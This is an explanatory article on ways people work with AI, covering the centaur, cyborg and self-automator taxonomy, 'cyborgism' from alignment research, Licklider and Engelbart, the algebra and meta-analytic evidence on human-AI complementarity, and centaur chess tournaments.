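# Human-AI collaboration: centaurs, cyborgs, autonomous systems and non-agentic augmentation

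## What separates one way of working with AI from another

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a computer program or a report to a client. One lawyer might ask a chatbot for a definition and write the rest of the brief alone, while another pastes in the whole case file and signs the brief the chatbot produces. Researchers in management, computer science and AI safety have named such arrangements centaur, cyborg, self-automator and autonomous system. These names don't fit together neatly, partly because some describe what the person does and others describe the machine.

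### The machines

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To produce writing, software picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers train the model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing.

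A model with only this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions as if continuing an exam. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay from AI alignment (research on how to make AI systems do what people intend), calls such models simulators because repeated sampling from them can imitate almost any character or situation that the opening text suggests.

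ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are assistants. Their developers train a base model further, first on examples of good replies and then with human ratings, so that it produces the kind of reply people rate highly. The second step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After this training, the model reliably answers questions in a fairly consistent character.

An agent is a system well described as having goals and choosing actions to reach them. Engineers commonly build one by connecting an assistant model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and running it in a loop, so that the result of each action is added to the text from which the model produces the next action. An agent is called an autonomous system when it plans and carries out a task with little or no human help along the way. The difference between an assistant and an agent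 is one of degree, and many products fall in between.

### Who decides what, and who decides how

The clearest scheme for describing the person's side of the collaboration comes from a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 consultants worked on a business problem with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants read interview notes and data on three brands of a fictional company, picked one for investment and wrote a memo to the chief executive. Nobody told them how to use the model. For each case, the researchers asked who selected what needed doing and who worked out how to do it.

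| | The person decides how | The AI decides much or all of how |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides what | Centaur | Cyborg |
| The AI decides what | Empty in the study | Self-automator |

A centaur keeps both decisions and uses the AI only for selected parts of the task. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then used the formula to do the calculation in Excel.

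A cyborg sets the aim but works with the AI continuously throughout the task, and much of the method comes from that exchange. Cyborgs in the study gave the model a persona, split the problem into pieces, pointed out contradictions in its replies, added data and reran the analysis. A self-automator hands everything over to the AI. These consultants typically copied all the data into one or two prompts and accepted the result with few or no edits. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that they chose the name as a warning that people who work this way may eventually automate themselves out of a job.

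Here, "what" refers to the choices within an assignment, such as which facts matter and which comparison should decide between two brands. The self-automators left these choices to GPT-4, but not the choice of assignment, since the researchers gave every consultant the same one. "The AI decides" is shorthand for the person accepting a choice that came from the model's output.

In the remaining cell, the AI picks the task and the person works out how to do it. Candelon and colleagues found nobody working this way, which they explain by saying that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it as well. That may be right, but the study's set-up also made this way of working difficult, because each consultant used a chat window that waited for prompts and didn't assign tasks. Dispatch software does assign them, so a repair technician may get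 her list of calls from an algorithm and still decide how to mend each boiler.

The writer Cory Doctorow calls something close to this a "reverse centaur", which he defines as "a machine head on a human body" (quoted in Blodgett, 2026, *The Reverse Centaur*). The fit is imperfect because Doctorow's reverse centaur is a mere appendage of the machine and has presumably lost the "how" as well as the "what". His ordinary centaur is also much broader than the one in the grid, since it includes anyone a machine assists, even a person driving a car. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) likewise uses "centaur" for any arrangement with the human in control, which would include most of the consultants the study calls cyborgs.

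Weiss sorts collaborations by how independently the AI works (autonomy) and how often it acts without waiting for a person (initiative). The what/how grid doesn't capture initiative. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, prefers a spectrum, from purely human work through centaur and minotaur (the beast's head on a man's body) to purely artificial work. A single spectrum doesn't show which kind of control a person has given up. A cyborg and the boiler technician both share control with a machine, but one has given up deciding what to do and the other how to do it.

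### One literature review, done six ways

Suppose a doctoral student has to review the research on whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades.

As a centaur, she chooses the research question, the databases and the criteria for including a study. She asks an AI assistant which terms medical researchers use for what education researchers call "start time", and asks it to explain a statistical method she half remembers. She reads the papers and writes the review herself, then has the assistant reword two clumsy paragraphs.

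As a cyborg, she chooses the question and then keeps the assistant open from the first search to the last draft. When it proposes grouping the studies by the pupils' age, she objects that study design matters more, and it produces a new outline that combines the two. She moves a paper that was in the wrong column of a draft table, then asks the assistant what a hostile reviewer would object to. By the end, she would struggle to say whether she or the assistant thought of the structure.

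A student working as a self-automator uploads forty papers and the assignment sheet to an AI, asks for a three-thousand-word review, changes the title and hands it in. The AI, rather than any person, determines whether the review treats school attendance as an outcome or as a side issue.

The empty cell would describe her work if software chose which abstracts she assessed next and she judged each one herself. Machine-learning researchers already have a similar procedure called "active learning", which Tong (2026) describes in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. A model selects the examples that a human should label, usually the hardest or most ambiguous ones.

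With an autonomous system, she types one sentence. The system plans the search, queries the databases, downloads and screens the papers, extracts the numbers, writes code to pool them, and delivers a review some hours later. She may behave just as the self-automator does, but the system does much more. It even picks the papers, and it takes dozens of actions she never sees. She could also use the same system without self-automating, by writing a strict protocol beforehand and checking a sample of the extracted numbers against the papers.

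The last way uses a base model as a thinking aid. This is non-agentic augmentation, in which AI without goals of its own extends a person's thinking. The student writes the opening lines of an imaginary referee's report by a sleep researcher who distrusts this whole literature, and has the model continue it ten times. Most of the continuations are dull. In one, the reviewer cites a study that does not exist. Base models readily invent citations because they predict plausible text, whether or not it is true. In another, the reviewer notes that a district that changes its start times often changes its bus routes in the same year. The student keeps that sentence, deletes the rest, and continues from there. She then goes back to the real papers to see whether any of them accounted for the bus routes. She makes every choice about what to keep from the model's output, and she should check any fact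 she takes from it.

Terms such as "centaur" and "self-automator" describe how someone handles a particular piece of work, so the same student could be a centaur for the statistics and a self-automator for the reference list in one afternoon. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard suggests that the most valuable professional may be someone who switches between modes as the task requires.

### Two meanings of "cyborg"

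In the consultant study, a cyborg is someone who gives the AI considerable control over the method. Candelon and colleagues write that the boundary between human and AI thinking became "deliberately blurred" for these people. Alignment researchers use "cyborg" to mean nearly the opposite.

Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, coined the term "cyborgism" for a proposal to speed up alignment research by combining humans with language models that have no goals. *Cyborgism* defines a cyborg as a system that combines human and artificial thought but is coordinated only by human preferences. It describes thinking as a long series of small mental steps, most of which simply follow their own rules. In an agent, preferences intervene at critical points, and their small effects add up to a consistent direction. On this account, a base model produces the steps without preferences to direct them,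 so the human remains in control even if the model writes most of the text. Using an assistant or an agent instead would add a second set of preferences that nobody can inspect.

A management researcher would call the student in the long exchange with the assistant a typical cyborg, but she doesn't meet the alignment researcher's definition. Training has given the assistant tendencies of its own, perhaps towards tidy groupings or towards agreeing with her, and these influence the review throughout. In the consultant study, some cyborgs accepted wrong answers after GPT-4 confidently justified them, and the alignment definition is meant to exclude this kind of second steering. The student with the ten continuations is a cyborg in the alignment sense, but she has no obvious place in the grid because she is in constant contact with the model, like a cyborg, and keeps the decisions, like a centaur.

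Both senses of "cyborg" involve close contact between human and model, but the alignment sense is stricter because it also requires the human to stay in control. That makes it harder to apply. A manager can see from a chat log whether an employee went back and forth with the model, but not whose preferences steered the work. *Cyborgism* concedes that its intuitions about agency are neither formal nor well understood, and that researchers could build a system in which the human is not the source of agency.

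### Why "human in the loop" does not tell these cases apart

Companies and regulators often ask for a "human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify who is in charge. Candelon and colleagues argue that it fits all three groups of consultants equally well, since in each group a person was present throughout, gave the instructions and submitted the memo. The usual records, such as counts of accepted outputs, may also fail to distinguish a self-automator who accepts a draft at once from a cyborg who accepts one after an hour of arguing with the AI.

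Engineers use "human in the loop" more narrowly, which adds to the confusion. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, studied customer-service software from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They reserved the term for one of six arrangements, in which an AI agent works on its own and calls in a person when it is uncertain. They use "human in command" where a person must approve every proposal before it takes effect. By this usage, none of the consultants was in the loop, because GPT-4 never escalated anything to them. Tong uses "human in the loop" for people whose feedback helps to evaluate and improve a model. *Cyborgism* applies it to its own proposal, in which a human makes all the choices that matter.

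The phrase means only that a person is involved somewhere in the process. Whether that person is a centaur or just approves the AI's output depends on which decisions are theirs and whether they have what they need to decide differently.

### Licklider and Engelbart

These questions predate language models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) started from a log of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once wanted to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two of the experimenters had defined their noise measure in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable and a few seconds on seeing what they showed. He also noticed that he chose which problems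 to attempt largely by how much clerical labour they would take.

Licklider's division of labour follows from the log. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and step in when something very improbable happened. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and retrieve information. It might also offer simple evaluations of a course of action, but he gave it a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

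The arrangement described so far is a centaur, but Licklider also wanted the computer to help formulate the problem, through trial and error in which it exposed flaws in the person's reasoning or turned up unexpected results. He compared this to thinking with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own, which is much closer to how a cyborg works. He did not want a third kind of system, already common in 1960, that designers had meant to be fully automatic but that had fallen short. The people left in such systems did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", and Doctorow's reverse centaur is a later version of the same idea.

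Licklider did not expect human-computer symbiosis to last for ever. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions in the distant future, but that a long and productive interim would come first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That would leave about fifteen years to use the symbiosis once people had developed it, though Licklider said the period might be ten years or five hundred.

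Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was more interested in what a person could do with a computer than in what the computer might become. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and solve the problems in it. His opening example is an architect at a screen three feet across, working with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect designs the layout, places the walls and moves the whole structure by five feet when it looks wrong. The clerk draws the hillside from any angle and keeps the architect's lists. When it calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

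Engelbart counted four means of augmentation: artifacts (including computers), language, methodology and training. He thought intelligence comes from the way these parts work together with the person, so augmentation makes the whole system more intelligent, not the person's native mind. He also singled out an "executive capability", which calls on the right sub-process at the right moment, and located all of the system's methodology in it. He traced this capability to habit, learned method, intuition and even prejudice, all of which the person supplies. In the terms of the grid, this capability is the "how", and it stays with the human.

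Licklider's and Engelbart's texts are closer than Tong suggests. Tong reads them as the start of a sixty-year quarrel, in which Licklider treats the computer as a co-equal colleague and Engelbart treats it as a tool. That reading is partly right, but Licklider gives his colleague the clerical work and a secondary role in judgement, and Engelbart gives his tool a job title. Both leave the goals to the person. They differ more over method. Licklider hoped for surprises from the machine, while Engelbart hoped to redesign the person's whole way of working around it.

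Engelbart also proposed that tools affect how people work, which can be true even of tools with no goals. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slow and imprecise, hurrying made the letters larger, and writing a short passage twice tired the hand and arm. If this had been the only way to write, he suggested, people would have kept fewer records and written fewer long arguments, and commerce and government would have developed differently. He offered this as a hypothesis, which the experiment doesn't prove. If he was right, a person who keeps every decision about how to work is still choosing among the methods that her tools make easy.

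## When a human and an AI together do better than either alone

Engelbart wanted computers to let people do more than they could unaided. This improvement is an augmentation gain, and a study can measure it by comparing people who work alone with people who work with an AI. Complementarity, which many papers call "synergy", is a stricter standard. It requires a human and an AI to do better together than either does alone, so the study must also test the AI by itself.

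A study that doesn't test the AI alone can lead to the opposite practical conclusion from one that does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent of the time when they saw an AI's prediction. Those two results suggest giving people the AI, but the AI was right 73 per cent of the time by itself, so it would have been better to use the AI without people if accuracy was all that mattered.

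Most experiments would have missed this because they didn't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 451 experiments on people working with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and only 54 of them included that test.

Augmentation gain is still the right measure in some settings. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital can't use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it.

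### When the person has the last word

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Simple algebra shows when such a pair can do better than the AI alone.

Suppose a pathologist and an AI both classify 1,000 tissue slides as cancerous or harmless. She decides on her own first, then looks at the AI's answer and settles on a final one. When the two agree, she leaves the answer as it is. Five quantities determine the pair's score:

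- *b* is the share of slides that both get right.
- *h* is the share that only the human gets right.
- *m* is the share that only the machine gets right.
- *a* is how often she rightly adopts the AI's answer, out of the slides that only the AI gets right.
- *r* is how often she wrongly gives way, out of the slides that only she gets right.

The pair gets all of *b*, the part of *m* where she switches and the part of *h* where she holds firm, so its score is *b* + *ma* + *h*(1 − *r*). The AI alone scores *b* + *m*. Subtracting one from the other, the pair beats the AI only if

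*h*(1 − *r*) > *m*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the AI's mistakes that she corrects, and the right side is the AI's correct answers that she overrules. To beat her unaided score of *b* + *h*, she needs only *ma* > *hr*, which is much easier when the AI is better than she is.

Suppose a pathologist and an AI read the same 1,000 slides. Both are right on 700, only she is right on 100, only the AI is right on 150, and both are wrong on 50. Alone, she scores 80 per cent and the AI 85 per cent. If she accepts the AI's answer on 70 per cent of the slides where only it is right, and on half of those where only she is right, the pair gets 700 + 105 + 50 = 855 slides right, or 85.5 per cent. This counts as complementarity because the pair beats the AI alone, though by only five slides. If she instead accepts 60 per cent of the AI's good corrections, the pair scores 84 per cent, which is worse than the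 AI alone.

If the AI's accuracy rises to 95 per cent, both are right on 780 slides, only the pathologist is right on 20, and only the AI is right on 170. Her skill and the way she treats the AI's answers haven't changed, but the pair reaches only 90.9 per cent.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair against human | Pair against better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI, *a* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5 | 80% | 85% | 85.5% | +5.5 points | +0.5 points |
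| First AI, *a* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 | 80% | 85% | 84% | +4 points | −1 point |
| Improved AI, *a* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5 | 80% | 95% | 90.9% | +10.9 points | −4.1 points |

A study that compared only her work with and without the AI would show that the better AI had nearly doubled the benefit, from 5.5 to 10.9 points. It would not show that she and the AI together now score 4.1 points lower than the AI alone. If she still wrongly gave way half the time, she would have to adopt more than 94 per cent of the improved AI's good corrections to beat it. Even if she never wrongly gave way, she would need to adopt more than 88 per cent.

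Trusting the AI more isn't enough for the pair to outscore both her and the AI. When the two disagree about a slide, she doesn't know which of them is right, so more trust tends to raise *r* along with *a*. If she deferred to the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong, the pair's score would always fall between hers and the AI's. To beat both, she needs some ability to tell the AI's good corrections from its bad ones.

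Explanations did not provide that ability in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which tested them in experiments with more than 1,500 participants. The teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations made them no more accurate than showing how confident the AI was. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so *a* and *r* rose together. A confident tone or haste can also raise *r* by making people accept more wrong answers. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show *a* and *r* separately, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points to a pair of measures by Schemmer and colleagues that roughly correspond to *a* and 1 − *r*.

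The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions a rare error can be extremely harmful, so a person who catches such errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. With the improved AI, the pathologist corrects 10 slides the AI got wrong but introduces errors on 51 it got right. If the 10 are cancers the AI missed and the 51 are cancer-free slides now sent for an unnecessary second test, the pair is still the better choice as long as a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary test.

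### When the partners make the same mistakes

The partners' individual accuracies don't determine whether the pair can do better than either alone. Suppose the pathologist is still right on 80 per cent of slides and the first AI on 85 per cent, but the AI is also right on every slide she gets right. Then *b* is 0.80, *m* is 0.05 and *h* is zero. She can't correct any of the AI's errors, so the pair can at best match the AI.

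*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves more generally that no rule for combining the two partners' answers according to their confidence can beat the better partner if the correlation between their errors is above a critical value. On two collections of images, the theory's predicted team accuracy correlated with the observed accuracy at 0.94 and 0.91.

People and language models may well make many of the same mistakes, since the models learn from what people write. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that in research both may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. If so, the AI's agreement adds little independent evidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on real-world forecasting questions, current models' errors did not naturally meet the conditions for a pair to do better than either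 partner alone. Prompts designed to make the models err in different places from people had little effect. In an earlier experiment, *Who Should I Trust* (2023), pairs did do better than either partner alone, but only by about 3 to 4 per cent, because there were few cases that only one partner could handle.

One remedy is to train an AI for the cases its user finds hard, even if this makes the AI less accurate overall. The same pathologist, with the same habits, would reach 85.8 per cent with an AI that classifies only 84 per cent of the slides correctly (*b* = 0.65, *h* = 0.15, *m* = 0.19). This is slightly more than she reached with the AI that scored 85. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Each of its specialised components is less accurate than a standard model, but team accuracy was up to 9 per cent higher with the system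 than with the standard model.

A pair may lose its advantage as the AI improves. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a pair can beat both partners only while the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. People lose more by misusing a weak AI's advice than they gain from it, and they misuse a very strong AI's advice often enough that the AI does better alone. The range between these limits narrows as the overlap between human and AI grows, though when overlap is low even a weak AI is useful. The pathologist's AI passed the upper limit when it improved from 85 to 95 per cent.

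The algebra underestimates what a pair can achieve on some kinds of work. With two possible labels, a pair can't be right when both partners are wrong. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team's answer need not match either partner's. If a person estimates a quantity at 90 and the AI at 110, they can settle on 100. With many categories to choose from, discussion may lead them to one that neither first proposed. A program or a report leaves even more room for this, since each partner can supply parts the other lacks.

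### The average over 106 experiments

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tests with different scoring, the review used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the pairs did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* reports that the pair did better than either partner alone in only 30 per cent of the review's cases.

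The pair tended to beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). This is partly because the AI's lead over the human equals *m* − *h*, so a larger lead means more good answers the person can spoil for each bad one they can correct.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason: people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. Another task from Cabrera and colleagues, classifying pictures of birds, fits this idea. The AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. As a rough calculation, suppose that human and AI errors were independent in both tasks. Then only one partner would have been right on about 36 per cent of the birds and 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. To reach their actual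 scores, people must have sided with the right partner in about 86 per cent of those cases for birds, but only 60 per cent for reviews. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of those review cases.

Results also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, pairs did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but this gain was not statistically significant. It came from only 34 results, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

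Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that creative work usually combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between their answers. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate subtasks in advance, which is how a centaur would often work. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but it came from only four results and could easily be due to chance.

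The overall average may be too gloomy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that most of the research had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the AI.

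Pairs did somewhat better in experiments that did give this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with complementarity when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. That may be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original review. This evidence is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

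### Reviews of generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues have since built AutoAnalysis, a set of AI agents that find papers, extract the numbers and update the pooled results on a schedule. It covers only generative AI. Its run of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 results from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier review.

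Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experiment also tested the AI alone, the pairs also did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown, but generative AI has not eliminated it. Removing unusual experiments shrinks the estimated loss to −0.20.

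As with the pathologist, people gained most over their unaided performance when the AI was the stronger partner. The AI's advantage was mainly in decision tasks, while in creation tasks people and AI alone did about equally well. Pairs also did better, relative to both people alone and the better partner alone, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. This supports the 2024 review's suggestion about separate subtasks, but it is only a correlation. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately, so experiments with a division of labour may have had something else in common that helped. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

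The agents may also have misread some papers. A second agent, built on a model from a different developer, checked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. A more serious limit is that AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and developers have usually replaced the tested model by the time a paper appears.

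Reviews of particular fields are less conclusive. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone was about as creative as people alone (*g* = −0.05), and people with AI were more creative than people without it (*g* = 0.27). This hints that people and AI together are more creative than either alone, but the two figures come from partly different studies. The ideas of people who used AI were also much less varied (*g* = −0.86), so a company that asks a hundred people to come up with ideas using AI may get better ideas but find that many are similar.

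There is much less evidence in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Together they suggest that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so clinicians with the model could have been far less accurate or far more accurate. Two other studies used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment and found an improvement of about 5 percentage points. Working with the model saved no time overall. It improved the quality of documentation, but roughly 26 to 36 per cent of the output contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than the model.

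### Making advertisements with an AI partner

In most of these experiments, the AI only gives advice. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, let the AI work on the product directly. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the shared workspace, and the software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act. It could send messages, rewrite the text, choose pictures or make new ones with the image generator DALL-E 3, but only the human could submit an advertisement. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person.

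The teams produced 11,024 advertisements. People working with an AI agent submitted 50 per cent more per person than people working with a human partner. Because a human team had two people, it still produced about a third more advertisements than one person with the agent. Ju and Aral therefore describe the agent as a partial substitute for a second person.

Other people then rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. The human-AI teams' text scored 0.33 points higher and their images 0.13 points lower, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of team's advertisements. The human-AI advertisements were also more alike, as Holzner and colleagues' review would suggest. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. Overall, the two kinds of team did about equally well. Advertisements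 with better text tended to get more clicks, and those with better images tended to cost less per click, so the human-AI teams' stronger text and weaker images seem to have offset each other.

People working with the agent sent 62 per cent more messages, and more of their messages were about the task. They made 62 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Those who left more of the writing to the agent produced better text but no better images, and they submitted fewer and less varied advertisements. These differences may partly reflect who chose to delegate, because Ju and Aral did not assign people to delegate more or less.

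The experiment compares an AI partner with a human one, which may be the more useful comparison for a manager deciding whether to hire. No person or agent worked alone, so the experiment doesn't test complementarity or even an augmentation gain in the usual sense. Every agent used GPT-4o, so the results also don't show what a stronger model would change. The weaker images are probably the result most likely to go out of date, because they depend on what GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 could do with pictures in 2024.

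### Programming tasks chosen to defeat the AI

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They wrote 45 templates for programming tasks that were meant to be too confusing for an AI alone and too laborious for a person alone. Some had vague requirements or put essential information in a diagram, and many involved long, repetitive code. The 45 participants, all students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They had an hour for each task.

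People working alone passed 17 of 90 attempts (18.89 per cent), and people working with the AI passed 28 of 90 (31.11 per cent). The AI alone passed 0.67 per cent of its tasks. On the hardest tasks, people passed 2 of 30 attempts alone and 7 of 30 with the AI.

If this were like classifying slides, the pair could have passed at most 19.56 per cent of tasks, the sum of the two partners' separate scores. More than 11 percentage points therefore seem to have come from tasks that neither partner would have passed alone, though the estimate is rough because there were so few attempts. This is possible because a program has many parts. On average, people's solutions passed 34 per cent of the individual tests, the AI's passed 19 per cent, and joint solutions passed 50 per cent. About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach proposed by the AI.

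The AI scored near zero by design, because Luo and colleagues kept a template only if a baseline model solved at most 5 per cent of its tasks and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10 per cent. Since the AI did so badly alone, beating the better of the two meant little more than beating the human, and complementarity was almost the same as an augmentation gain. The results show that people can get useful work out of an AI that fails on its own, but not how often programmers face such tasks.

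Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a human depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. They tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, which included neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra, the model that reads papers for AutoAnalysis. If a newer agent passed 40 per cent of the tasks by itself, a pair that still passed 31 per cent would do worse than the agent alone. The pair would probably improve with the newer agent too, but the pathologist's case shows that it might not improve as much.

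## Chess: from assisted players to engines alone

Chess programs, called engines, search through a huge number of possible continuations and score each candidate move. Within a few decades, they went from weaker than the best humans to far stronger. People have played tournaments with engines as partners since 1998, so chess offers an unusually long record of what happens to human-AI teams as the AI improves.

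### How an assisted game works

In advanced chess, each player may consult a chess engine on a computer during the game. The player first forms a plan, such as an attack on the enemy king, and thinks of a few moves that might begin it. She enters these moves with the replies she expects, and the engine's analysis shows which of her moves lose a piece or overlook something better. She compares the remaining lines, perhaps tries another, and decides. The engine often scores two or more moves about equally, and then she has to rely on her own judgement.

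This fits the consultant study's use of "centaur", since the player keeps both the plan and the decision. Chess players use the word more loosely, for any team of humans and engines, even one where the engine supplies nearly every move.

### The tournaments

Donald Michie suggested a form of "consultation chess" between man and machine in *New Scientist* in 1972. Garry Kasparov took up a similar idea after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce games without blunders, at a higher level than anyone had seen. In June 1998, he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both players used the engine Fritz 5 and had an hour each per game. The match ended 3–3.

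Freestyle chess dropped most of the restrictions. Players competed over the internet, in teams if they liked, and could consult any program or person. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won a large freestyle tournament in 2005 against a field that included grandmasters using engines. Kasparov thought their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions had outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess.

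The supercomputer Hydra also took part. It scored 3½ out of 8 without human help and 4 out of 8 with it, so neither version reached the quarter-finals. Operator errors and program faults contributed to its failure against teams of people and ordinary engines, but in the same month it beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. Hydra then won the April 2006 tournament by a full point and tied for fifth in June. Each event had too few games to establish exactly when engines caught up with the teams.

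By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines alone. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. That year, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third.

### Which human skills still counted

The amateurs' victory suggested that being good at chess mattered less once everyone had an engine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this with records of all official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. It compared the results of 112 people who had played in these events with their results in ordinary tournament games. In the engine tournaments, a person selected the engine, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases, and the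 engine then chose every move.

In ordinary chess, a player with a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a tiny one on avoiding losses. The strength of the engine made no detectable difference either, but some of the best engines were free and others cost about $60, so everyone could have a very strong one. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak engine would have done as well.

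Players whose record in centaur tournaments was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This finding is nearly circular, since it uses past centaur results to predict centaur results, so Krakowski and colleagues also tried a measure that did not depend on past results, the number of different engines each person had used. People who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

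They also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average of 1,994 was just below the 2,000 that the US Chess Federation requires for "expert" status. The researchers could not find a single explanation of how humans add value in engine tournaments, possibly because competitors keep their settings secret.

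Since centaurs mostly met other centaurs, the study can't show whether they were stronger than an engine alone.

Draws were also more common in games with engines, so skill could decide fewer of them. Draws made up 39 per cent of the ordinary games, 54 per cent of the centaur games and 77 per cent of the engine games. In centaur games, players made clearly bad moves about a sixth as often as in ordinary games.

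### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's play, the improvement should show up in these games.

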